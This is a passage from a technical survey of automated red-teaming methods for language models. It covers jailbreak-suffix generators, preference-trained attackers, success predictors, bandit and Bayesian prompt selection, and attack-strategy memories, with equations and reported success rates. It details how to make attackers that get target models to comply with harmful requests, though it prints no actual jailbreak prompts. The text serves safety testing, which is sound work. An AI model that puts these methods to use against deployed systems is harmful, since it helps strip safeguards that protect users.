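With 257 tries each, the trained generator succeeded on 99% of goals and the search on 94%. The search found more successful suffixes per goal (30 versus 12), although the generator's suffixes differed more from one another. The generator's main advantage was therefore speed. Liao and Sun also report a 1% success rate for GCG run separately on each goal, but they had picked 56 of the 100 test goals because that kind of search had failed on them.

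The times in the table exclude the searches that produced the training data. Searching separately for each of the 100 test goals took 122 hours. At that pace, searching for the 445 training goals would have taken about 540 hours, so the method saves time only if a team uses the generator for a great many new goals.

A follow-up study, *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024), found that a generator pretrained on ordinary language succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 78% for one trained from scratch, even though the suffixes are gibberish. Training on all the successes instead of a sample raised the rate to 96%. Using a stricter judge to filter out almost 1.6 million examples raised it to 99%. These last two gains are weak evidence because the test had only 50 goals, so three percentage points amount to one or two goals.

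Together, the changes raised the success rate within 100 attempts from 81% to 90% on the 100 test goals, when two judges had to agree that an attempt succeeded. The original generator scored 93% on the same test when only the more lenient judge counted, so the choice of judge made a bigger difference than the improved training.

These results concern models from 2023 and 2024, and defences were already improving. Kumar and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 2 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that detects and disrupts harmful activity inside the model. With 200 attempts per goal, their generator succeeded on none of the 100 test goals. It succeeded on 10 of the full set of 520 goals, which included those used in training.

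### Alternating between search and training

AmpleGCG finishes its search before training begins. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, instead alternate between the two, so that each improves the other. Their attacker adds readable text to a harmful request, and every round has two steps:

- **Search.** For each goal, the attacker proposes several dozen possible next words. A program scores each one by how likely it makes the target to comply and how natural the text sounds, then keeps the most promising versions and continues. The result is usually better than what the attacker would have written unaided.
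- **Training.** The attacker trains on what the search found. It draws its examples from a store of 256 prompts that favours those that jailbroke the target and those with good scores.

After training, the attacker generates better words, so the next search is more productive. The search needs the target's word probabilities but not its gradients, so each step takes less compute than in GCG.

Once trained, the attacker wrote a prompt in one or two seconds, while the older methods took at least 20 minutes to optimise one for a single goal. Training took about 16 hours on two GPUs for a target of 7 billion parameters. The older methods could optimise roughly 50 prompts in that time on similar hardware, so the attacker recovers its training time much sooner than AmpleGCG does.

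AdvPrompter's advantage over GCG depended on the number of attempts. On new goals against Vicuna 7B, AdvPrompter succeeded on 33% with one attempt, compared with 37% for GCG's shared suffix. With ten attempts, AdvPrompter reached 88% and GCG reached 83%. Extra attempts take almost no compute with AdvPrompter, whereas GCG has to run its search again for each new suffix.

Llama 2 7B was much harder to jailbreak. AdvPrompter succeeded on only 8% of new goals within ten attempts. The researchers then tried fine-tuning AdvPrompter on prompts that the search had found against Vicuna 13B, an easier target, before the usual training against Llama 2. The success rate rose to 46% because the Vicuna prompts supplied good examples, which the training loop had been short of.

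All these figures come from a judge that looks for refusal phrases. A stricter judge based on GPT-4 lowered the success rates by 10–15%, though the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

### How repeated training narrows the attacker

The equation for p_new shows why repeatedly training an attacker on its own successes makes its prompts less varied. Suppose the attacker starts by writing equal numbers of prompts from four families, with success rates of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Each round of training multiplies a family's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

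After the first round, the four products are 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125, which add up to 0.1875. Family A's new share is 0.1 / 0.1875, or 53%. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Rounds of training | Family A (40%) | Family B (20%) | Family C (10%) | Family D (5%) | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| 1 | 53% | 27% | 13% | 7% | 28% |
| 2 | 75% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 34% |
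| 3 | 88% | 11% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 37% |

This is diversity collapse. The loop is working as intended, since the mean success rate rises every round, but it rises only because family A makes up a growing share of the prompts. The attacker does not get better at writing prompts within a family, so on this model its success rate can never exceed family A's 40%.

The gains from further training also shrink. The mean success rate after one round equals the average of s² divided by the average of s, where s is the success rate of each prompt the attacker writes. This is higher than the old mean only if some prompts succeed more often than others, and those differences disappear as family A replaces the other families.

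In practice, the rarest families disappear completely. Before training, 1,000 attempts would yield about 12 successes from family D. After three rounds, 1,000 attempts would include only about two prompts from family D, with roughly an 8% chance that at least one succeeded, so the next training set would probably contain no examples of the family.

The trained attacker also depends heavily on family A. If the developer fixed the weakness behind that family after the third round, the attacker's success rate would fall from 37% to about 2%, while the original, untrained attacker would still succeed about 9% of the time. Training will also make a family of prompts more common if the judge wrongly counts it as successful, just as it would if the prompts worked.

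Training on the whole record, instead of only the latest successes, slows the collapse. If every round has the same number of attempts, family A's share after three rounds is 73% and the mean success rate is 34%. Giving each family equal total weight stops the shift, but a team can only do this for families it has identified. With equal weights, the mean success rate stays at 19% unless the attacker gets better within each family, which real training may well achieve.

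### Learning from failures too

Fine-tuning on successes leaves out the failed prompts, which make up most of the record. It can also teach the attacker patterns that don't affect whether a prompt works. For example, if successful and failed prompts all open with the same polite phrase, training on the successes would teach the attacker to use it. Comparing successes with failures would show that the phrase makes no difference.

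Preference training makes this comparison. Each training example is a pair of prompts for the same goal, one that succeeded (x⁺) and one that failed (x⁻). A common version, direct preference optimisation or DPO, uses this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(p_θ(x⁺) / p_ref(x⁺)) − log(p_θ(x⁻) / p_ref(x⁻)) ] )

Here p_ref is the attacker before training, p_θ is the attacker during training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how closely the attacker stays to its starting point. At the start, both ratios are 1, so the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the successful prompt and halves that of the failed one, the expression rises to about 1.39. With β = 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.41.

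A goal with 5 successes and 45 failures provides 225 possible success-failure pairs. Each success appears in 45 pairs, so a single false success would put a wrong preference into all 45. A goal on which every attempt failed provides no pairs, though teams most need help with goals like this.

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) avoids the second problem by ranking prompts by the probability the target model assigns to the wanted response, so a failed prompt can still rank above one that was further from succeeding. This requires access to the target's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their commercial models.

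Their first training stage needs no jailbreaks either. The researchers took ordinary user prompts from WildChat, recorded the target's responses, and trained an attacker to predict the prompt from the response. Every prompt is a correct example of how to get the response it received, whatever its purpose. The jailbreaks in WildChat might have helped, so the researchers repeated the experiment with purely synthetic conversations. The attacker still succeeded on all 50 harmful requests in the test.

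The second stage was DPO against Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, the attacker had to make the target reproduce a given harmful sentence exactly. When the best of 25 prompts was counted for each sentence, the success rate rose from 2.6% after the first stage to 98.8% after DPO. But the prompts became much less varied. In some DPO runs, the attacker learned mainly to ask the target to repeat the text. Too many rounds of DPO made the attacker produce gibberish, which the researchers attribute to training on data that had lost its variety.

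### Rewarding what earlier attackers would not write

To restore variety, Li and colleagues train a series of attackers, each of which starts again from the first-stage model. The reward for a prompt x that aims at a response y is

reward = log p_target(y | x) − λ log p_prev(x | y)

where p_prev is the average of all the earlier attackers and λ sets the strength of the second term. The first term favours prompts that work. The second favours prompts that the earlier attackers would be unlikely to write. With λ = 0.5, a prompt to which they give a probability of e⁻⁴⁰ gets 15 points more than one to which they give e⁻¹⁰, so it can win even if it works somewhat less well. The final attacker is a mixture of the whole series. The procedure is a form of Frank-Wolfe optimisation, a mathematical method from 1956 that builds up a solution by averaging a sequence of simpler ones.

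The researchers measured variety by entropy, which is higher when the attacker's choice of prompt is less predictable:

| Attacker | Exact harmful sentences: success | Entropy | Harmful requests: success | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 2.6% | 0.35 | 42% | 0.33 |
| First DPO attacker | 98.8% | 0.11 | 98% | 0.30 |
| Second | 95.3% | 0.48 | 88% | 0.29 |
| Third | 97.6% | 0.64 | 80% | 0.39 |
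| Fourth | 98.1% | 1.70 | 86% | 0.55 |
| Mixture of all four | 97.7% | 3.42 | 98% | 2.08 |

The mixture kept nearly all of the success and had far higher entropy, but higher entropy does not guarantee new kinds of attack. In the published examples of eliciting exact sentences, all four attackers still produce requests to repeat the text, and the later ones add garbled, repeated words, so some of the extra entropy is probably noise. In a separate test with harmless web text, however, the attackers used different approaches. The first mostly repeated the wanted passage, the second listed relevant facts, and the third wrote text that led naturally into the passage.

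That test also gives the clearest evidence that variety is useful. The mixture's average prompt was worse than the first DPO attacker's, but its best prompt out of several was better. The per-attempt success rate is therefore not enough to judge an attacker when a team can make many attempts per goal. The benefit was small when the researchers tried to elicit false claims. Within 25 attempts, the mixture succeeded on 85.2% of the claims and the first DPO attacker on 83.7%. Combining three attackers raised this to 93%, but that took 75 attempts, and the researchers do not report the first attacker's success rate with 75 attempts.

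A team can also penalise new prompts for resembling past successes. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains its attacker by reinforcement learning and subtracts a penalty when a new prompt shares too much wording or meaning with the attacker's earlier successes. Over 16 rounds of training, the success rate of its largest attacker against Qwen3-8B rose from 22% to 68%. This approach needs only the stored prompts, whereas the method of Li and colleagues also needs the earlier attackers. But it uses embeddings to measure similarity in meaning, so an attacker could reduce the penalty just by changing the subject.

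## Predicting which untried prompts will succeed

A team with a fine-tuned attacker normally sends every new prompt to the target model. A success predictor estimates each candidate's chance of success, so the team can send only the most promising ones. This helps when queries are slow or expensive and candidates are quick and inexpensive to write.

The predictor learns from failures as well as successes. It reads a goal and a prompt and produces a probability p. If y is 1 for a recorded success and 0 for a failure, the usual loss for one attempt is

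loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

A prediction of 90% costs 0.11 if the prompt worked and 2.30 if it failed, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 candidate prompts, of which 20 would work, and the predictor correctly classifies 80% of the working prompts and 80% of the rest. It keeps 16 working prompts and 196 others. When the team sends these 212 prompts, 7.5% succeed, compared with 2% if it had sent all 1,000. Without the predictor, getting 16 successes would take about 800 queries. But the team never sends the four working prompts that the predictor rejected, and these may be the ones least like the prompts in past results. The predictor also learns from the judge's verdicts, so it learns the judge's mistakes.

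### Ranking prompts for the same goal

Success rates vary so much between topics that a prompt that works 30% of the time may be the best available for one goal and the worst for another. A single scale for all topics can therefore mislead a predictor. In *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to compare two prompts for the same goal and predict which has the higher success rate. They took 80 harmful questions, wrote 75 prompts for each using one type of attack, and sent every prompt 20 times to each of three target models.

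| What was new in the test | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|
| Only the pairing of the prompts | 99% |
| The prompts, for questions used in training | 83–84% |
| The questions | 69–79% |

A predictor that estimated success rates directly picked the more successful prompt in a pair only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had left out the closest comparisons, pairs whose success rates differed by less than 20 percentage points. The predictor did better, at 79–91%, when it only had to pick the prompt less likely to draw a short refusal. The researchers attribute the difference to the judge, because whether a long answer is harmful is more a matter of opinion than whether the target refused.

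Ranking the prompts from these comparisons and trying them in that order cut the average number of queries an attacker would need for a first success by 62–88%. In the case that took the most queries, the number fell from 127 to 16. The calculation assumes that the attacker sends a useless prompt 20 times before giving up on it, which inflates the number of queries needed when trying prompts in random order. Training also used 60 × 75 × 20 = 90,000 queries per target. A team that didn't already have the record would need about 800 new questions, saving 111 queries on each, to make up for those used in training.

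### Allowing for uncertainty

A team that always sends the top-ranked prompt will keep testing the kinds of prompts it already knows work. To find other kinds, it has to rank prompts somewhat higher when it knows little about them.

Take three tactics. A has worked 8 times in 10, B once in 2, and nobody has tried C. Before seeing any results, the team treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After s successes and f failures, its beliefs about the rate follow a Beta distribution with parameters a = s + 1 and b = f + 1, where

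mean = a / (a + b)

standard deviation = √( ab / [(a + b)²(a + b + 1)] )

The team scores each tactic by its mean plus two standard deviations, which is roughly the highest success rate it still considers plausible:

| Tactic | Record | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| B | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| C | untried | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.08 |

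The team tries C next. (A score can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.) If C fails, its score drops to 0.80 and the team returns to A. If A also fails, its score drops to 0.94 and the team tries B.

The uniform prior gives an untried tactic a generous average success rate of 50%. If the team's record shows that a typical tactic works about 2% of the time, the team could instead start from a Beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 49. The scores then become 0.24 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.06 for C, and the team stays with A. With thousands of untried tactics, the uniform prior would lead the team to try nearly all of them before going back to A.

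Choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards is called a bandit problem. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, used bandit methods to choose among 70 known jailbreaks for 15 open-weight models. Testing every jailbreak on all 9,036 of their training requests would take more than 630,000 queries per model. Their method instead tries one jailbreak per request, starting with equal probabilities and raising the probabilities of jailbreaks that work. For new requests, the attacker can keep the learned probabilities fixed or continue updating them.

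The best bandit attack succeeded on 97% of new requests, averaged over the 15 models. On OpenAI's gpt-oss models, its success rate was around 40% higher than that of the jailbreak that did best on average across all the models. The best jailbreak evidently depends on the target model, so a ranking learned on one model may work poorly on another.

### Bayesian red teaming

The table for A, B and C treats each tactic separately, so a success with A doesn't change the entry for C. That wastes information if the two are similar. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* introduced Bayesian red teaming, which uses each result to update its predictions for similar prompts too.

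The method models the scores with a Gaussian process. This treats the unknown scores of all the prompts as draws from one joint normal distribution, in which prompts with nearby embeddings have strongly correlated scores. In the simplest case, every score has mean 0 and variance 1 before testing, and the team has tested one prompt, which scored y. For another prompt whose score has correlation ρ with the first, the prediction is

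mean = ρy

variance = 1 − ρ²

If an untried prompt is very similar to a tested prompt with result y, its predicted result is close to y, with little uncertainty. The prediction for a distant prompt stays near 0 and keeps almost all of its original uncertainty. With many tested prompts, the same calculation uses a matrix of correlations.

To pick the next prompt, the method calculates the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a candidate's score f(x) would exceed a reference value f⁺, counting any shortfall as zero:

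EI(x) = E[ max(f(x) − f⁺, 0) ]

The reference is usually the best score so far, because Bayesian optimisation was designed to find a single best option. A red team wants many successes. The judge here scores replies from −1 to 1 and counts anything above 0 as offensive, so a reply at 0.3 is as much a success as one at 0.8. The method therefore caps past scores at 0 before taking the best. Suppose the one tested prompt scored 0.8:

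| Candidate | Correlation | Mean | Standard deviation | EI over 0.8 | EI over 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Far | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The usual rule would score the two candidates equally, but the capped rule scores the near one clearly higher because it is very likely to be another success.

Left alone, the capped rule would collect near-copies, so the method subtracts a penalty for repetition. It maximises

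f(x) − λ × Self-BLEU(x together with the successes so far)

where Self-BLEU measures shared wording. The program can compute the second term exactly from the text, without querying the target, so it only has to predict the first. It adjusts λ during the run according to how varied the successes are.

The simpler version of the method selects prompts from a fixed pool. Another version also replaces a few words in each prompt, with one Gaussian process to choose the prompt and a second to choose the edit. The researchers tested both on BlenderBot-3B, an early chatbot, with 20,000 queries per method. They used two pools of machine-written opening lines, 1 million from the language model Bloom and 500,000 from OPT-66B:

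| Method | Offensive replies, Bloom pool | Self-BLEU, Bloom pool | Offensive replies, OPT pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.8% | 51.6 | 4.2% |
| Rudest prompts first | 7.8% | 51.9 | 41.5% |
| Bayesian selection | 10.3% | 50.8 | 11.4% |
| Bayesian selection, given rudeness scores | 12.4% | 50.8 | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned generator | 12.0% | 58.9 | 41.9% |
| Bayesian selection with edits | 39.1% | 48.6 | 70.8% |

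On the Bloom pool, Bayesian selection found nearly 13 times as many successes as random selection, without reducing their variety. The fine-tuned generator did slightly better but repeated itself more, and its training used the chatbot's replies to the entire pool, which required a million queries on top of its 20,000. The editing version beat the generator by a wide margin with a small fraction of the queries.

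On the OPT pool, sending the rudest prompts worked almost four times as well as Bayesian selection without rudeness scores. Much of the predictable pattern was therefore that rude prompts get rude replies. In a harder test, offensive prompts were removed from the Bloom pool and the methods were barred from writing new ones. The editing version, with rudeness scores, still succeeded on 15.6% of its queries, compared with 5.4% for the fine-tuned generator and 0.6% for random selection. So the method does find patterns beyond rudeness, at least on a chatbot much easier to provoke than current models.

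### Choosing among trillions of combinations

A contextual bandit also predicts from features of each option, but it can replace the Gaussian process with a neural network, which handles long records better. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the US bank Capital One applied one to the data behind WildTeaming, which combines requests and tactics at random. They used 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. Combining one request with one tactic, as in their main experiments, gives about 670 million possibilities, and using two tactics per request gives more than 8 trillion.

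Each trial has five steps:

1. A program draws 500 combinations at random.
2. A small neural network predicts the success of each one and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. For each combination, the program draws a random score from a normal distribution with that mean and uncertainty, then picks the combination with the highest score.
4. The attacker model writes a prompt from the chosen request and tactic, the target responds, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judges the response.
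5. The network trains on the results so far, and the program bars a combination that succeeded from being used again.

The random draw in step 3, called Thompson sampling, has the same purpose as adding two standard deviations. It lets uncertain combinations be tried, because they sometimes draw a high score. The setting λ (unrelated to the λ in Bayesian red teaming) controls how wide the distributions are. The researchers compared an exploring bandit, with λ = 1, to an exploiting one, with λ = 0.1 or 0.01.

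The network can be small, with only 2,201 parameters, because the embedding model already places similar texts close together. Each verdict therefore also informs predictions for similar combinations. With embeddings from a model that captures similarity in meaning less well, the bandit learned more slowly and succeeded less often.

Each run lasted 10,000 trials. Similarity here is the average cosine similarity between successful prompts, so a lower figure means more variety:

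| Target | Method | Success rate | Different requests that succeeded | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Random | 25.2% | 2,408 | 0.27 |
| | Exploring | 36.3% | 3,021 | 0.27 |
| | Exploiting | 56.7% | 2,613 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 70B | Random | 8.8% | 864 | 0.26 |
| | Exploring | 15.5% | 1,321 | 0.27 |
| | Exploiting | 45.0% | 1,052 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Random | 18.3% | 1,763 | 0.27 |
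| | Exploring | 24.7% | 2,240 | 0.27 |
| | Exploiting | 55.8% | 1,900 | 0.35 |

The exploiting bandit has by far the highest success rates, but most of its extra successes are on requests that had already worked. Against Llama 3 70B, it had five times as many successes as random combination but succeeded on only 22% more requests. The exploring bandit had about a third as many successes as the exploiting one but covered more requests, 1,321 compared with 1,052. It covered more requests against all three targets, which matters more to a team that wants to know how many different goals its model can fail on.

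The exploiting bandit's successful prompts also became more similar as it learned. Against Mistral 7B, their similarity rose from 0.26 in the first 500 successes to 0.42 by the end, while the exploring bandit's stayed near 0.27. In a separate experiment, combining three tactics with each request reduced the number of successes but increased the number of different requests.

Some of the improvement probably comes from choosing easier requests, because the bandit selects requests as well as tactics. It can raise its success rate by favouring requests that the target seldom refuses or that the judge flags too readily. The exploiting bandit came to favour medical and health topics, and in one of the published successes the target only agrees that exercise can replace therapy.

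A test on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, fixed the request and let the bandit choose only the tactic. The bandit succeeded on 100% of 400 requests against Mistral 7B and 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. The best rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, scored 97.6% and 67.2%. According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, the bandit had trained for 10,000 trials before the test and had up to 150 attempts per request, and the rivals' scores came from earlier publications.

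The comparison also lacks a baseline of random combination with the same 150 attempts. With a success rate of 8.8% per attempt, random combination might also score highly, although requests differ in difficulty and the two experiments used different judges. Without this baseline, the HarmBench result provides little evidence of how much the bandit's training helped.

### Moving a predictor to another target

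Zymet and colleagues also trained bandits on one target and used them on another without further training:

| Target | Bandit trained on | Random | Exploring | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 18.4% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | 25.2% | 31.2% | 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |

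Every transferred bandit beat random combination. The exploring bandit had a higher success rate on Llama 3 after training on Mistral than after training on Llama 3 itself, but the comparison is uneven because the figure for the bandit trained on Llama 3 includes its early trials, when it had learned almost nothing, while the transferred bandit was already trained. The exploiting bandit lost nearly half of its success rate when it moved from Mistral to Llama 3, which suggests that more of what it had learned was specific to Mistral.

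This kind of transfer could help with a well-defended target, where successes are too rare to learn from quickly. A bandit trained first on an easier model could start with useful predictions. However, the experiment covers only two open-weight models, and neither is recent. A run also took 70 to 120 GPU hours, though the attacker, target and judge used almost all of that time, and random combination took about as long.

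*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) predicts a new model's overall jailbreak rate rather than which prompts will succeed against it. It compares the model's responses to between 1 and 100 test prompts with those of 50 models whose jailbreak rates are known. The estimate can help a company decide which of its models most needs better defences.

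### Predicting unfamiliar kinds of attack

In all these experiments, the predictor was trained on the kinds of attack it later ranked. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested predictors on kinds of attack left out of training. They collected 10,800 attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran them on five open-weight models.

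Their predictors were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The target model processes a prompt, and the probe uses the activations at the last token (a word or word fragment) to predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. The target doesn't have to write a response, but the researchers need access to its internals. They balanced the data so that half of the attempts were successes, and trained the probes on 80% of it.

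On the remaining 20%, which included all the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Accuracy on the left-out method averaged less than 70% for most models and was often worse than random guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, for which the probes were much more accurate on left-out methods.

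A probe can do well on familiar attacks just by identifying the method that produced each prompt. On the Mistral model, the typical method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%, so the method is a good guide to whether a prompt will succeed. This doesn't help with methods missing from the past results. If the probe's accuracy is below chance, using it is worse than choosing prompts at random, because the team would tend to send prompts that fail and discard ones that work.

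Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features inside the model. They also used the probes to alter the target's activations, which could raise or lower how often it complied, so the probes had detected something that affects compliance. The researchers acknowledge that a feature common to all jailbreaks might still exist, but they did not find one with these probes.

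A team can check its own predictor the same way, by leaving whole families of attack out of the training data instead of random attempts. If accuracy drops sharply on those families, the predictor is still useful for finding more prompts from known ones. The team then has good reason to reserve some queries for prompts with low predicted scores, because the training data will only include an unfamiliar family if somebody tries it.

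Features that cause jailbreaks might generalize better than features that only correlate with them. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, looked for such causes in 35,000 attempts, which combined 100 templates with 50 harmful requests and tested each combination on seven models. They described each prompt by 37 features that a person can understand, such as its length, its tone and the number of steps in the task. They trained a model to predict the type of response and to produce a graph of which features influence which outcomes.

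The predictor scored 0.81 on F1, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds. With randomly shuffled labels, the score fell to 0.66, and the graph shrank from 213 links to 78. The model had therefore found real patterns, but they raised its score by only 0.15. The researchers split the data to balance the types of response, so the same templates could appear in both training and testing. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would predict the success of unfamiliar attacks.

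In the graph, the top five direct causes of harmful answers include giving the model an admirable character to play, adding background information and increasing the number of steps. The same five are also the top causes of answers that contain warnings, and four of them are among the top causes of refusals, so the list alone is a poor guide to which prompts will work.

A better test is to change the features and measure the effect. Pan and colleagues trained a model to strengthen the features in weak prompts. On held-out prompts, the success rate rose from 23.7% to 28.0% for a Qwen model and from 14.3% to 15.1% for Llama 3. Padding prompts to a similar length had little effect on Qwen and slightly lowered the rate for Llama 3, so length doesn't explain the gains.

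On two public benchmarks, the improvement was smallest for Llama 3 (from 1.0% to 1.15%) and largest for Baichuan2 (from 11.0% to 26.8%). The effect extends beyond the original prompts, but unevenly. The researchers did not report rewriting prompts to strengthen features outside their list of causes, so some of the gain could come from rewriting itself. All the training attacks were templates, so a graph built from them may not apply to prompts that an optimiser or another language model writes from scratch.

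## Showing past attempts to the attacker model

A team can also use its record of past attempts without training anything. If the team puts a few of these attempts in the attacker model's prompt, the model tends to continue the pattern, which researchers call in-context learning. Because the model's parameters don't change, the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

The few-shot generator of Perez and colleagues showed the attacker model five past attempts as examples, drawn from a fixed pool. If nothing in the pool works well, no choice of examples will help much. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the examples as the attack goes on.

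### Updating the examples after each success

FLIRT begins with a few prompts written by people. The attacker model reads an instruction and four examples, then writes a new prompt for the target. If the prompt fails, the examples stay as they are. If it succeeds, one of these rules decides whether it replaces an example:

- **First in, first out** drops the oldest example. The human-written prompts soon disappear, and the attack can drift away from its purpose.
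- **Last in, first out** replaces the most recent addition, so three of the original examples never change.
- **Scoring** tries the new prompt in each of the four positions and keeps the best of the resulting lists, or the old list if that scores higher.
- **Scoring, newest only** replaces the most recent addition if that improves the score, and forces a replacement after a long stretch without one.

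In its simplest form, the score of a list is the sum of the judge's scores for its examples. The researchers also tried adding a term for variety:

score = Σ (judge's score for each example) + λ × Σ over pairs (1 − similarity of the pair)

They tested FLIRT mainly on versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and once on GPT-Neo, a small early language model. Each run produced 1,000 prompts. The table uses the score without the variety term:

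| Rule | Unsafe images, medium-safety Stable Diffusion | Unique prompts | Toxic text, GPT-Neo | Unique prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | 23.9% | 98.7% | 9.9% | 100% |
| First in, first out | 54.7% | 66.8% | 38.8% | 93.8% |
| Last in, first out | 49.8% | 96.8% | 46.2% | 94.4% |
| Scoring | 90.8% | 30.8% | 50.9% | 84.8% |
| Scoring, newest only | 56.3% | 95.1% | 52.4% | 95.3% |

On the image generator, last in, first out found more different successes than scoring, although scoring had almost twice as many in total, counting repeats. Only about 308 of scoring's 1,000 prompts were different, so it found at most about 308 different successes. Last in, first out had 498 successes, of which at most 32 were repeats, so it found at least 466 different ones.

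With BLOOM as the attacker and a weaker safety setting, scoring succeeded 86.6% of the time, but only 3.9% of its prompts were unique, so it repeated about 39 prompts for the whole run. Diversity collapse can therefore happen without any training. Raising λ made the prompts more varied but less successful. Penalizing toxic wording also lowered the success rate, from 93.2% to 53.6% on the standard Stable Diffusion model, while cutting the share of toxic prompts from 82.7% to 6.7%.

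Every updating rule beat the fixed pool by a wide margin, even though the fixed-pool method used 1,000 extra queries to fill its pool. That is good evidence for updating the examples, but the targets were old and weakly defended. In a human evaluation reported in *FERRET* (2026), FLIRT succeeded on 4.8% of its single-turn attempts and FERRET, a newer attack framework, on 6%.

Amazon (2025) adapted FLIRT to test its Nova models. It started with prompts that human evaluators had flagged, then fed each round's successful prompts into the next. It ran the process separately for each category of harm, which at least stops one category from crowding out the others.

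### Turning attempts into reusable lessons

A prompt that worked on goal 17 may be a poor example for goal 301, because the attacker can copy its details instead of its method. A strategy memory stores something more general. In its full form, it works in four steps:

1. **Summarise.** A language model reads an attempt and describes in a few sentences what the prompt did and how well it worked.
2. **Store.** A program saves the summary with a score and an embedding, which serves as its address.
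3. **Retrieve.** When a new goal arrives, the program finds the entries with the nearest embeddings and puts them in the attacker's prompt.
4. **Revise.** After the new attempt, the program updates the scores of the entries that the attacker used.

An entry might record that family A had worked on 8 of 10 attempts, mostly for goals about fraud.

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategy as any change to a prompt that raised its score. Its summariser compares a weaker prompt with a stronger one and describes the difference. It also receives the list of existing strategies, so that it doesn't store the same one twice.

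The program indexes each entry by the embedding of the target's response to the weaker prompt. If the target later responds to another prompt in a similar way, the same change may help again. The program finds the entries with the most similar responses, then keeps those with the largest gains in score. If the best gain is above 5 points, the attacker gets that strategy alone. If it is between 2 and 5, the attacker gets several strategies to combine. If it is below 2, the attacker gets an instruction to avoid the retrieved strategies and invent something else. The first attempt on any goal uses no strategy, since there is no response to compare yet.

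*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a toolbox of ready-made attacks, some written by people and others programmed by a separate agent that searches recent research papers. Its memory mostly records how well these attacks work. One part holds past test cases and the attacks chosen for them. A second keeps a running record of each attack's success rate, how many queries it takes and how often it has been used. The memory also tracks combinations of attacks. A third part lists what the attacker has already tried on the current case.

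Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, draw a lesson from every attempt. A judge scores the response from 1 to 10. If the score is 10, the strategy goes into a store of effective strategies, with guidance on how to use it. Strategies that score between 5 and 10 go into a store of promising ones, with suggestions for improvement. Those that score lower go into a store of ineffective ones, with an explanation of the failure and advice on what to avoid. For a new goal, the program finds the most similar past goals and retrieves three entries from each store.

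| | AutoDAN-Turbo | AutoRedTeamer | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Changes that raised a prompt's score | Past cases, and statistics on attacks and combinations | A lesson from each attempt |
| Failures | Kept only as the weaker half of a pair | Counted in the success rates | Kept, with advice on what to avoid |
| Retrieval | By similar target response, then by gain | By similar test case | By similar goal |
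| Scores revised after use | No such step described | Yes | No such step described |
| Success rate with and without memory | Not in the main experiments | 69% and 43% | 72% and 49% |

Only AutoRedTeamer clearly carries out the fourth step. The other two add new entries as they learn, but each old entry keeps the score from the attempt that produced it.

### What the memory adds

To measure how much the memory helps, Zhou and colleagues ran the system with and without it on 240 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the target. The full system succeeded on 69% of them. Without the memory, the attacker model chose attacks by its own judgement and succeeded on 43%. Choosing attacks at random succeeded on 12%. The attacker's general knowledge therefore accounts for more of the improvement over random choice (31 points) than the memory does (26 points), but the gain from the memory is still large.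 The memory also reduced the average number of queries from 24 to 16.

Liu, Chen and colleagues removed one part of ASTRA at a time. Each version had ten attempts per goal on 400 goals, and the figures are averages over five targets:

| Version of ASTRA | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.9% | 2.9 |
| No store of failures | 65.4% | 3.1 |
| No store of promising attempts | 65.3% | 3.3 |
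| Raw logs instead of summaries | 61.7% | 3.9 |
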